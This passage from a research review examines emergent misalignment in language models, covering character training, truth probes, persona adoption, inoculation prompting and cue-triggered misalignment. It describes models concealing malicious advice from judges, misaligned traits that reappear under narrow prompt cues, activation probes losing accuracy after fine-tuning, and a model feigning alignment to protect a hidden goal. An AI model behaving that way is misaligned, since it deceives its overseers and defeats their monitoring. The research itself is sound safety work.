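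Hao and Ho's models would allow a better test because they already have different trained identities, and Tagliabue and colleagues suggested comparing such models in the same conversations. A proposal to delete the weights threatens a model that identifies with its weights, but not one that identifies with its goal. Researchers could give both models this proposal and subtract one model's activations from the other's. The resulting direction might represent a threat to the self, or only the subject of weights. If it represents a threat to the self, it should also become active when the model that identifies with its goal faces a proposal to replace that goal.

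Ablating the direction would then test whether it affects behavior. If it does, each model should become less protective of the attribute it identifies with, while its other answers stay mostly the same. If a model still protected that attribute, it would have to be using something else, such as a memorized rule about when it ends.

To connect this with misalignment, researchers could train all five versions on the same bad advice and test whether steering along the self direction strengthens the misbehavior. If it did so in only one version, that would suggest that integration depends on how the model represents itself.

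## Character training followed by harmful fine-tuning

Hao and Ho gave each model a definition of itself but no personality. Character training aims to give a model a whole personality, which might make it harder to corrupt afterwards. AI companies don't publish their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). Other researchers have since put those models through harmful fine-tuning.

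### How Open Character Training works

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into each of three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most of the characters are defined by style, such as humorous, sarcastic, poetic or mathematical. One, which later work calls "goodness", puts the flourishing of humanity first, and another gives malicious advice that looks helpful.

Each character starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's list includes a statement that it is willing to joke about its own imperfections.

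Preference training comes next. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts as its ordinary self. Direct preference optimization then treats the in-character answer y₊ as the better one and the ordinary answer y₋ as the worse one:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when in-character answers become more likely or ordinary answers become less likely, so this stage pushes the model toward the new character and away from its old default. The trained model might therefore score low on the original Assistant Axis even if the new character had fully become its default.

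In the last stage, the model writes about itself and then trains on what it wrote. It produces 10,000 answers to reflective prompts, such as one asking for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. This is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, one Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

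### How firmly the character holds

To test whether the models were only playing a role, Maiya and colleagues told them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier trained to recognize the 11 characters to identify each one from the answers. Models given only a constitution in their system prompt often reverted to sounding like the ordinary assistant. Character-trained models stayed in character most consistently on average. Steering also kept Llama and Gemma in character well, but not Qwen.

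In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". After preference training alone, the classifier recognized the character with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.79 in Llama, 0.66 in Qwen and 0.84 in Gemma. After the introspective stage, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The comparison didn't hold the amount of training fixed, so some of that gain could come from the extra training rather than from its introspective content.

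Both tests measure whether a model still sounds like its character. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) also examined values, using language models to judge how well the 11 Qwen characters' answers to moral dilemmas fit each of the 11 constitutions. On average, a character gained 156 points over the original Qwen on its own constitution, on a scale similar to chess ratings. But the sarcastic character also gained 140 points on the malicious constitution, more than the malicious character's 115. Prompting the original model with the sarcastic constitution didn't have this effect.

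The scoring method gives more weight to judges that rank high on a constitution, which, according to the paper, makes less sense when the constitution is malicious. Even so, the result suggests that training a style can also instill unwanted values.

### Eleven characters and three harmful datasets

*Context Awareness*, a project posted on LessWrong in March 2026, tested whether a trained character protects a model from emergent misalignment. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the 11 Qwen characters and the original Qwen on harmful data. They asked each model eight general questions, 50 times each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers counted answers scoring 30 or below as critically misaligned.

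The paper describes the harmful data in two ways. According to the overview and methods notes, the models were trained on insecure code and tested on finance, medicine and sports. The results section instead describes separate training runs on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice, each followed by the same eight questions. The second description must be correct for the headline figures, which combine 1,200 answers per character from the three advice datasets. These figures exclude insecure code because it caused hardly any misalignment in any of the models.

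The table shows the share of critically misaligned answers for the original Qwen and two of the characters. The sports figure for the humorous character and the overall figure for the mathematical one are calculated from the published rates.

| Character training | Medical advice | Financial advice | Sports advice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Humorous | 8.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
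| Mathematical | 9.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

All 11 characters had overall rates between 4.4% and 6.0%, lower than that of the original model, which had no character training. But 52 of the original model's 84 critical answers came after training on medical advice, so its overall rate mostly reflects that dataset. After training on financial advice, the mathematical and nonchalant characters did slightly worse than the original model.

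The differences are also small for the amount of data. If every answer were independent, the gap between the original model and the humorous character would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the gap to the malicious character, at 6.0%, would be only about one. But the answers come from asking one model the same eight questions repeatedly, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The 11 comparisons also share a single baseline, so if the original Qwen happened to come out of fine-tuning worse than usual, every character would look protective. This could realistically happen, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently when researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

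The effects were much larger in Llama 3.1 8B, in both directions. None of the 1,200 answers from the loving character scored below 50, and neither did any of the 1,200 from the goodness character. The sarcastic character gave critically misaligned answers 17.2% of the time. Its average alignment was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for Llama without character training. In Qwen, the sarcastic character's rate was 5.3%, below the baseline.

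The Llama result fits OpenAI's finding that several of the features behind misalignment in GPT-4o represent sarcasm. In the comments under the post, one of the researchers added that Llama's worst answers tended to be sneering and repetitive, often opening with "Oh yes" or "Ah yes". Qwen's worst answers were mostly not sarcastic and looked more like a direct change of values. The harmful data may therefore have strengthened something in Llama that character training had already made part of the default assistant. If so, this is the closest these experiments come to an integrated trait. It would help to know how the sarcastic Llama model scored before the harmful training, because a judge that takes irony literally might have marked it as misaligned from the start.

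### A direction taken from the baseline

The researchers behind *Context Awareness* also looked inside the Qwen models. They averaged the original model's activations over its answers before and after harmful fine-tuning, and used the difference as a misalignment direction:

u = (h̄_after − h̄_before) / |h̄_after − h̄_before|

They did this at each of the 28 layers, then projected the activations of the original model and the goodness character onto u at successive checkpoints during training. The original model's projection rose quickly and then leveled off. The goodness character's rose more slowly and leveled off substantially lower, at every layer. The researchers conclude that character training makes a model resist misaligned representations internally, not only in its answers.

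This appears to be the only published measurement of activations in character-trained models during harmful fine-tuning, but it can understate how far those models move compared with the original model. The direction u is defined as the direction of the original model's average change by the last checkpoint, so the reading captures all of that change. It captures all of another model's change only if that change points the same way. For example, if the original model moves by (3, 4), which has length 5, then u is (0.6, 0.8) and the reading rises by 5. If the goodness character moves by (5, 0), it has moved just as far, but its reading rises by only 3.

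A lower reading can therefore mean that the model changed less or that it changed in a different direction. Reporting the total length of each model's shift would distinguish these cases, as would measuring the shift along a second direction taken from the goodness character's own fine-tuning.

Like the shifts in earlier experiments, this direction includes general effects of fine-tuning. Each model's activations come from its own answers, so the goodness character could get a lower reading partly because its answers were better.

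Two further tests would strengthen the inference. The sarcastic Llama model became more misaligned than its baseline, so it should also move further than that baseline along a direction derived in the same way from Llama. If the goodness character is better behaved because it moved less along u, steering it along u by the difference should make it about as misaligned as the original Qwen.

### Identity or inertia

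In character training, a constitution applies each trait to many different situations, and the introspective stage has the model reflect on its own behavior. The researchers suggest that this helps because it teaches the model to recognize what kind of message it is dealing with, so that it can treat a bad training example as information about one task rather than about its own character.

One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that any additional fine-tuning might make a model harder to change afterwards. The commenter thought the study should have included a control model fine-tuned on neutral, varied data for the same number of steps before the harmful training. The similar results for the malicious, mathematical and humorous Qwen characters fit the commenter's explanation at least as well as the researchers' own.

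One of the researchers agreed that several confounders were plausible and said they were considering three controls. The first would put a neutral constitution, with traits such as "I respond to questions when asked", through the same pipeline. The second would be ordinary LoRA training on varied data without a constitution. The third would be a similar amount of standard training in helpfulness and honesty. No results from these controls appear to have been published.

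The original post includes one partial control, a constitution containing only the skills the researchers theorize are protective, such as keeping a training example separate from one's own values. After harmful fine-tuning, the model trained on it gave critically misaligned answers 7.9% of the time, slightly more often than the baseline model, which had no character training. The rate was 3.8% for the best version that combined such skills with the goodness traits. Taken at face value, the first result counts against the theory and against the idea that the pipeline protects a model whatever the constitution contains. But the counts are small, at 19 and 9 answers out of 240, when the baseline rate would give about 17.

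Character training might also only delay misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, broad misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. A character-trained model that learns the bad advice more slowly would therefore look protected after one pass through the data, even if it eventually became just as misaligned. The goodness character's reading leveled off, which is some evidence against a delay, but a learning rate that shrinks toward the end of training can flatten any curve. It would be fairer to compare the models after training each one until they all give equally bad advice on the training subject.

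Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to that comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using a different kind of training. They rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in 5% of its reinforcement learning data. This is identity training only in a broad sense, because the model was taught traits but not what it is. They then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a model that had not had this reinforcement learning.

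| Test | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model's medical answers got nearly as bad as the comparison model's on HealthBench, but it stayed much better aligned elsewhere. Slow learning alone can't easily explain that pattern. However, the comparison model had skipped all of the reinforcement learning, including the part unrelated to beneficial traits, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench aligned behavior.

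Two models already trained for other experiments in the same paper could settle this. One received an equal amount of standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant improvement on alignment tests. Fine-tuning both on the bad medical advice would show whether the beneficial traits made the difference.

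Researchers can also subtract the effect of generic training. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained one small set of weight changes on text written to reflect a constitution and another on control text, then subtracted the second from the first. The result defended models against jailbreaks better than the constitution's weight changes did alone. For jailbreaks, at least, the content of a constitution seems to matter, not only the extra training. Applying the same subtraction before harmful fine-tuning would directly test the inertia explanation.

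*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained a model on additional positive text about AI, which made it better aligned. The model still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad financial, medical or sports advice, as did the models pretrained without that text. This suggests that if character training does protect a model from harmful fine-tuning, it must do more than lower the starting rate of misbehavior.

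### A malicious character that passes the test

The malicious character is the most puzzling case. Its constitution includes taking quiet pleasure in causing harm, yet after harmful fine-tuning it gave slightly fewer critically misaligned answers than the original Qwen. Before that fine-tuning, it scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment, based on 80 responses.

Character training did change this model. Maiya and colleagues found that its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. But under its constitution, the model is meant to avoid open hostility and give advice that misleads while seeming helpful. The eight standard questions and their judge apparently couldn't detect that kind of malice, so the lower rate after fine-tuning may reflect better concealment rather than protection. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

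A model like this could be useful for checking measurements of integration. Its developers deliberately built the misaligned trait into the default character, so a sound geometric test should classify the trait as integrated. A test that found no link between malice and the model's default direction would be flawed. The humorous character would be a suitable comparison because it went through the same process without the malice.

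The malicious character may still be less firmly established than a benign one. *Side Effects of Character Training* combined three trained characters (loving, sarcastic and malicious) with three prompts describing the same characters. Training explained 95.2% of the variation in scores on the loving constitution, and the prompt explained 4.8%. On the malicious constitution, the prompt explained 57.4%. A loving prompt undid most of the malicious model's traits, while harmful prompts had little effect on the loving model. The paper suggests that this difference comes from Qwen's earlier training in helpfulness and honesty, or from its pretraining. Identity training may therefore integrate a trait less firmly when the trait conflicts with what the model learned before.

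### How far the character reaches

If a trained character disappears outside ordinary chat, it is unlikely to protect the model there. In a replication posted on LessWrong, other researchers tested ten of the characters in all three models, leaving out the malicious one. In chat, they closely reproduced the original results, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.94. They also gave the models tools and tasks that ended with sending an email. When they ran the same classifier on the emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

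Chance is about 0.09, so the emails still showed some of the character. The introspective stage helped here too, since models with only preference training scored between 0.18 and 0.26. But much of what looked like a new default identity in chat was missing when the same model worked as an agent.

The fall probably overstates how much of the character was gone, because the classifier was trained on chat answers rather than emails. A commenter also pointed out that there is good reason for a model to keep its own personality out of text it writes on a user's behalf, and suggested testing emails written in ordinary chat. Measuring the projection of the model's activations on a character's direction while it writes a plain email could also help. If the projection stayed high, the character would still be active but unexpressed. If it fell, the trained identity would be tied to the chat format.

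If integration means that a character's traits activate together across contexts, even the benign characters are only partly integrated, at least as far as the text shows. Character training may not deeply change what a model represents as true either, since it shifted truth probes no more than harmful fine-tuning did when *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared the two with matched amounts of data.

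### Reversing the order

In all these experiments, character training came before harmful fine-tuning. They can show how well an identity resists a new trait, but not what identity training does to a trait the model already has. No published study appears to have reversed the order while measuring activations.

Several studies come close to this design, including the re-alignment experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues and the consciousness training by Weckauff and colleagues. In *Emergent misalignment and realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues made a misaligned model less misaligned by fine-tuning it on positive text about AI. A reader objected that unrelated text might have worked just as well, by making the model forget the harmful training. This experiment, in which the harmful training comes first, also lacks a control that uses neutral text.

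*A list of research directions in character training*, a LessWrong post, argues that the source of the training text would matter. If a model that behaves well only to protect a hidden goal writes its own character-training data, the hidden goal produces every aligned-sounding sentence. Training on those sentences could reinforce the connection between the goal and the aligned-sounding text. Training on another model's text might rely on different internal mechanisms, so that the deceptive ones weaken over time. The post presents this as an untested idea.

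In Open Character Training, another model writes the preferred answers used in the second stage, and the model being trained writes the introspective text used in the third. If the argument is right, the third stage is more likely than the second to make a misaligned trait part of the new identity. Subliminal learning could have the same effect.

An experiment could start with a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice and give it the humorous character. The goodness constitution would be less informative because it trains directly against the misaligned trait. One copy of the model would train on its own introspective text, another on text from a humorous model that had never been misaligned, and a third on a neutral constitution. Researchers would extract the misaligned direction and the new character's direction from each copy, then steer along the character direction. If strengthening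 the humorous character also increased harmful advice, and did so most in the copy trained on its own text, identity training would have integrated the trait. The trait would have stayed separate if harmful advice appeared only when the model stopped acting in character.

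## Truth probes: acting a character or taking on its beliefs

A model can write in character without representing what it writes as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black used truth probes to test whether this happens. They compared models playing historical figures with models that had become misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. If a misaligned model were only acting, its activations should still represent its harmful claims as false.

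### How a truth probe works

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false simple factual statements. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activation at the last token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token can draw only on the text before it, so information from the whole statement comes together at the last token.

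The probe itself is a logistic regression:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the truth direction, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. Researchers can then use the probe to score statements that were not in its training data.

The main test compares false statements that a character would have believed with false statements that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that an ether carries light waves but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false by modern knowledge, so a probe that tracks only modern truth should score them about equally. If the ether claim's score rises relative to the other's when the model plays Darwin, the character's beliefs have affected the probe's scores. The researchers had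 a language model write 120 statements of each kind for 15 characters, including ten real people and five typical figures of an era, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

They changed the models in five ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that suggest the character without naming it
- persona fine-tuning, which is LoRA training on 300 answers in character
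- Open Character Training, with a constitution for each character
- fine-tuning on bad medical advice, to produce emergent misalignment instead of a historical figure

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and replications used the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The misaligned models read different false statements, 200 in each of 13 categories. The categories included denials of atrocities, claims that AI should seize power, and harmless errors about geography.

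Raw probe scores aren't comparable between models, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them:

calibrated score = (s − s̄_false) / (s̄_true − s̄_false)

Here s is a statement's score, and the other two terms are the model's average scores for known false and known true statements. If those averages are −3 and +5, a statement that scores −1 gets (−1 + 3) / 8 = 0.25, a quarter of the way from false to true.

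### From saying to believing

The researchers also tested the models' behavior. In one test, they wrote a false claim as the model's own answer, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows how far the probe readings moved toward "true" and how often the models stood by the claims or reasoned from them.

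| Training | Llama: shift toward true | Llama: claims defended | Llama: claims used in reasoning | Qwen: shift toward true | Qwen: claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.04 | 17.3% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.089 | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% | +0.15 | 43% |

On Qwen, the models used the claims in reasoning 26.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning and 53.8% after character training.

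After persona fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the character in 98.4% of answers, but it backed down easily when challenged. In one exchange, the model fine-tuned as Darwin claimed that the ether fills all of space. When challenged, it said it was no physicist and withdrew the claim, still in a Victorian voice. By contrast, a misaligned model that had defended Pol Pot's evacuation of cities repeated its defense when challenged.

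The shifts in the table measure different things, so they are not on one scale. The figure for persona fine-tuning is the rise in the score of the character's false beliefs. For character training, it is how much more those beliefs rose than the matched false statements. For emergent misalignment, it is the rise for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, the two categories that moved most. The character-training figure for Llama also comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text fell to chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, which is more reliable, the gap between the two kinds of false statement was +0.201 after character training and close to zero after persona fine-tuning, so character training still ranks above persona fine-tuning in this fairer comparison.

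Character training also lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the character's era would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. Persona fine-tuning did not lower these scores. The character-trained Llama models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. These results are some of the best evidence that character training can change more than how a model speaks.

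The behavioral tests are less informative about misaligned beliefs. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including harmless errors about geography. They defended false claims more often than true ones (56% compared with 35% on Llama), so they weren't refusing to back down from everything. But how much a category's probe score rose didn't significantly predict how often the models defended claims in that category. The character-trained Llama models were more selective, defending 62% of their character's beliefs and 13.5% of the matched false statements.

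Harmful fine-tuning used far more examples than persona fine-tuning, which could have explained its larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical dataset. On Llama, the Lovelace model shifted by +0.17, compared with +0.44 for the misaligned model. However, the main result for a misaligned Llama trained on that many examples was +0.28. If a repeat can differ by 0.16, a difference of 0.1 between two kinds of training is weak evidence that their effects differ.

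### When the truth direction rotates

A probe fitted to one model may not work on a fine-tuned version of it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested unchanged safety probes on two small models. After LoRA training, the probes lost substantial accuracy in about 43% of the tests. Retraining them recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was usually still in the activations but represented differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that undoing the rotation of the model's representations recovered only about half of the loss.

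The truth direction moved a lot in the misaligned models. The cosine between the directions before and after harmful fine-tuning was 0.58 in Llama, an angle of about 55°, and 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They kept the original probe for the prompts and biographical examples because those don't change the weights.

A retrained probe might pick up a different property from the original one. To check, the researchers scored the misaligned models with the original probe and scale. With these, the shift for denials of atrocities rose from +0.29 to +0.48 in Llama and from +0.16 to +0.52 in Qwen, which means the retrained probes hadn't created the effect. But the published check covers only the two historical categories, so it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning raised the original probe's score for every statement.

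The result for character training depends more on the choice of probe. With the original probe and scale, the gap at Llama's layer 56 fell from +0.201 to +0.04. When the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the scale for the trained model, the gap rose to +0.39, almost ten times the reading with the original scale. On Qwen, the original probe reversed the order of the two training methods, with a gap of +0.089 after persona fine-tuning and +0.050 after character training.

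Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the rotation is a sign that the model's worldview has changed. Persona fine-tuning left the direction nearly in place at layer 30 (a cosine of 0.97), which fits their idea that such training only points the model to a character it already contains. But character training rotated the direction more than harmful fine-tuning did, to an average cosine of 0.40 at layer 56, even though it apparently changed beliefs less.

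Further training can also rotate directions routinely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with versions that their developers or another company had trained further. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. In the versions trained on another model's reasoning, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt was long, had rotated by similar amounts. Probes trained on the base models worked almost as well on the further-trained versions. A probe measures movement only along its own direction, so a representation can rotate in ways that hardly affect the score. To treat the 55° rotation as evidence about beliefs, researchers would need to show that unrelated directions in the misaligned models rotated less.

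### Truth for whom?

A truth probe may also track something that usually accompanies truth, such as following instructions, since chat models mostly do both. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe similar to Sturgeon's scored 0.07, far below chance (0.5), because it almost always ranked the wrong answer above the correct one.

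This matters for the historical characters because, when a prompt tells the model to be Darwin, a statement about the ether complies with the prompt but a statement about the Sun circling the Earth doesn't. Some of the gap between the two kinds of statement could reflect compliance. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the direction separating them is almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003), which partly answers this concern. The problem is smaller for the misaligned models, since they had no character to comply with.

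Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe that avoids the confusion by including questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so that the true answer and the obedient answer differed. They tested it on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. Under the same character prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 at ranking true answers above the character's false ones, while the older probe scored 0.607. The model evidently still represents what its default assistant would call true while playing a character, which supports the view that prompted role-play is shallow.

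A truth probe's readings can change over a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which a model came to claim consciousness or spiritual powers, using a probe designed to withstand instructions to answer falsely. In Gemma 3 27B, the readings for basic science questions stayed about the same, but those for questions about the conversation's subject reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped with each change of speaker. A science-fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect.

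No weights changed in these conversations, so a claim can register as true on a truth probe only while the model plays a certain role. A shift on the probe therefore doesn't by itself show a lasting change in the model.

### A persona without its values

A model can adopt a persona's voice without adopting its beliefs about the world or other traits, such as its values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built Personascope, a set of 30 behavioral tests, to compare how fully a model adopts an identity with how far its values move. Adoption depth covers whether the model claims to be the persona and keeps doing so when asked to drop the act. Value drift mainly covers whether it complies with harmful requests and gives misaligned answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

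They turned GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. Every version introduced itself as Voldemort.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with certain tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt naming him only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
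| System prompt telling it to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The clearest difference between the two system prompts is that only one tells the model to answer in character. Without that instruction, the model still adopted personas deeply, but value drift fell by more than two thirds. A persona called Spiral, which a short mystical text brings out in GPT-4o, reached an adoption depth of 0.81 and refused all 40 harmful requests in its own strange voice.

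Berczi and colleagues found no configuration with high value drift and low adoption, and took this as a sign that behavior doesn't change without a change of identity. But nearly all their tests began with a named persona. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and the model still gave nearly normal answers to "Who are you?", so values can change while the stated identity stays nearly the same.

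The scores come from a language-model judge and, for most configurations, only eight samples per test. They also depend on wording, since one question about the model's relationship to the assistant produced the expected answer 80% of the time when phrased as a leading question but never when left open-ended. Still, the gap between Spiral's identity and its behavior is too large for wording alone to explain. Personascope doesn't measure activations, so it can't show whether any of these personas changed what the model represents as true.

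### Belief depth and integration

The truth probes give some support to the case for integration in emergently misaligned models. These models were trained on medical data and were not asked to play a character, yet their representations of atrocity denials shifted toward "true" when they only read the statements. That is hard to explain if the misbehavior is only a performance for certain prompts. The character-trained models, however, were tested with their persona prompt in place, so their shift may depend on it.

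But the claims that moved most are about history. Statements that AI should dominate people are more relevant to a misaligned self, and they rose by only 0.12 in Llama and fell by 0.10 in Qwen 3 8B. False statements that belittle kindness and charity also rose by 0.12 in Llama. The probes give little sign that these models adopted a new view of their own role in particular.

Models that believe a falsehood more deeply can be less misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught Qwen3.6-27B single false facts, then used a truth probe to measure how strongly each resulting model still favored the true version. Among the models instructed to assert the falsehood, those that still favored the truth most gave the most misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 across 12 facts. Models that represented the falsehood as true were the least misaligned. The researchers think the conflict between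 what a model says and what it represents as true causes the harm. In support of this, models trained instead on data presenting a world where the same false facts were true mostly believed them more deeply and were less misaligned. But the two kinds of data led to different amounts of misalignment even at the same level of belief, so the conflict doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Even so, a low belief reading is no reason to conclude that a model's misalignment is superficial.

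A belief also differs from a trait, which is a tendency of a particular character. A truth probe scores a statement about the world, regardless of who is speaking. An honest historian and a con artist can agree on every date in a textbook. Similarly, a model could represent a false claim as true for all its characters, which would make the claim part of their shared beliefs rather than the assistant's identity.

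Researchers could test this by having a misaligned model read the same statements as itself and as several harmless characters. If denials of atrocities scored as true in every case, the change would be general, but if they did so only for the default assistant, the belief would be tied to that character. Researchers could then test causation by moving the activations back toward the original reading and checking whether the misbehavior stopped. The probe's direction may be a poor choice for that step. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examined three models and found that, in all of them, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best changed it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between average activations.

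## Misaligned traits that stay hidden behind a context

The clearest examples of misaligned traits separate from a model's default identity come from methods developers use to prevent emergent misalignment. Some of these methods leave the trait in the model but tie it to a particular kind of prompt, so it rarely shows in ordinary conversation.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw as a general habit. Developers keep the training answers but add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in capitalized Spanish, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model almost always answered in English but often still used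 capitals.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented most of the broad misbehavior (emergent misalignment) that training on three datasets, including insecure code, otherwise caused. The models still learned the narrow task.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so it has less to learn from them and training puts less pressure on its general behavior. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but no flaws did not prevent misalignment, which supports this explanation. Preventative steering applies the same idea with a vector instead of an instruction. After the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B that the character Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The equivalent instruction worked less well in a matching test with Alice, who writes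 in capitals.

The instruction may also give the model a context to attach the trait to. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that even an arbitrary prompt, repeated in every training example, can keep learned traits, including wanted ones, from appearing when the prompt is absent. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next restored the wanted traits but also brought back more of the unwanted ones.

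A simplified calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let x be the model's level of the trait in every context, c the extra level when the training prompt is present, and t the level that best fits the data. If the loss is ½(x + c − t)², training raises x and c equally until they add up to t. Suppose x starts at 0 and t is 8. If the prompt has no effect at first, x and c both rise to 4, so the trait falls to 4 when the prompt is removed. If the prompt already produces a level of 6, only 2 is left to learn, so x rises to 1 and the trait falls to 1 without the prompt. In both cases, restoring the prompt brings the trait back to 8.

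Real models may not divide what they learn this way, and inoculation can also reduce how much of the trait they learn. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Some of the protection remained even when the training prompt was present.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

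Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehavior that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues, usually ones that resemble the training data. They found it after three common remedies: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Even narrow cues could bring out misbehavior as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

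In one mixing experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, the highest rate among the three sea-related questions the paper highlights.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat in the training data hid more of the misalignment. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time by default, but a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string raised this to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was 22%.

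Later training on good data left much less misalignment. After 10,000 examples, 0.41% of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, or roughly ten in 2,400. That was still about ten times the default rate, so the quick re-alignment OpenAI reported may also have left a little misalignment.

After inoculation, the training prompt brought the misbehavior back, but so did prompts with a harmless meaning. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned when they were told in a system prompt that they were maximally truth-seeking. The same prompt did not make the original GPT-4.1 or models trained on secure code misaligned.

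Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the hidden trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question had a certain format, and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When the question had that format but there was no system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training instruction, the inoculated models nearly always called themselves Hitler, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts worded much like it triggered the persona.

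### Results from reinforcement learning

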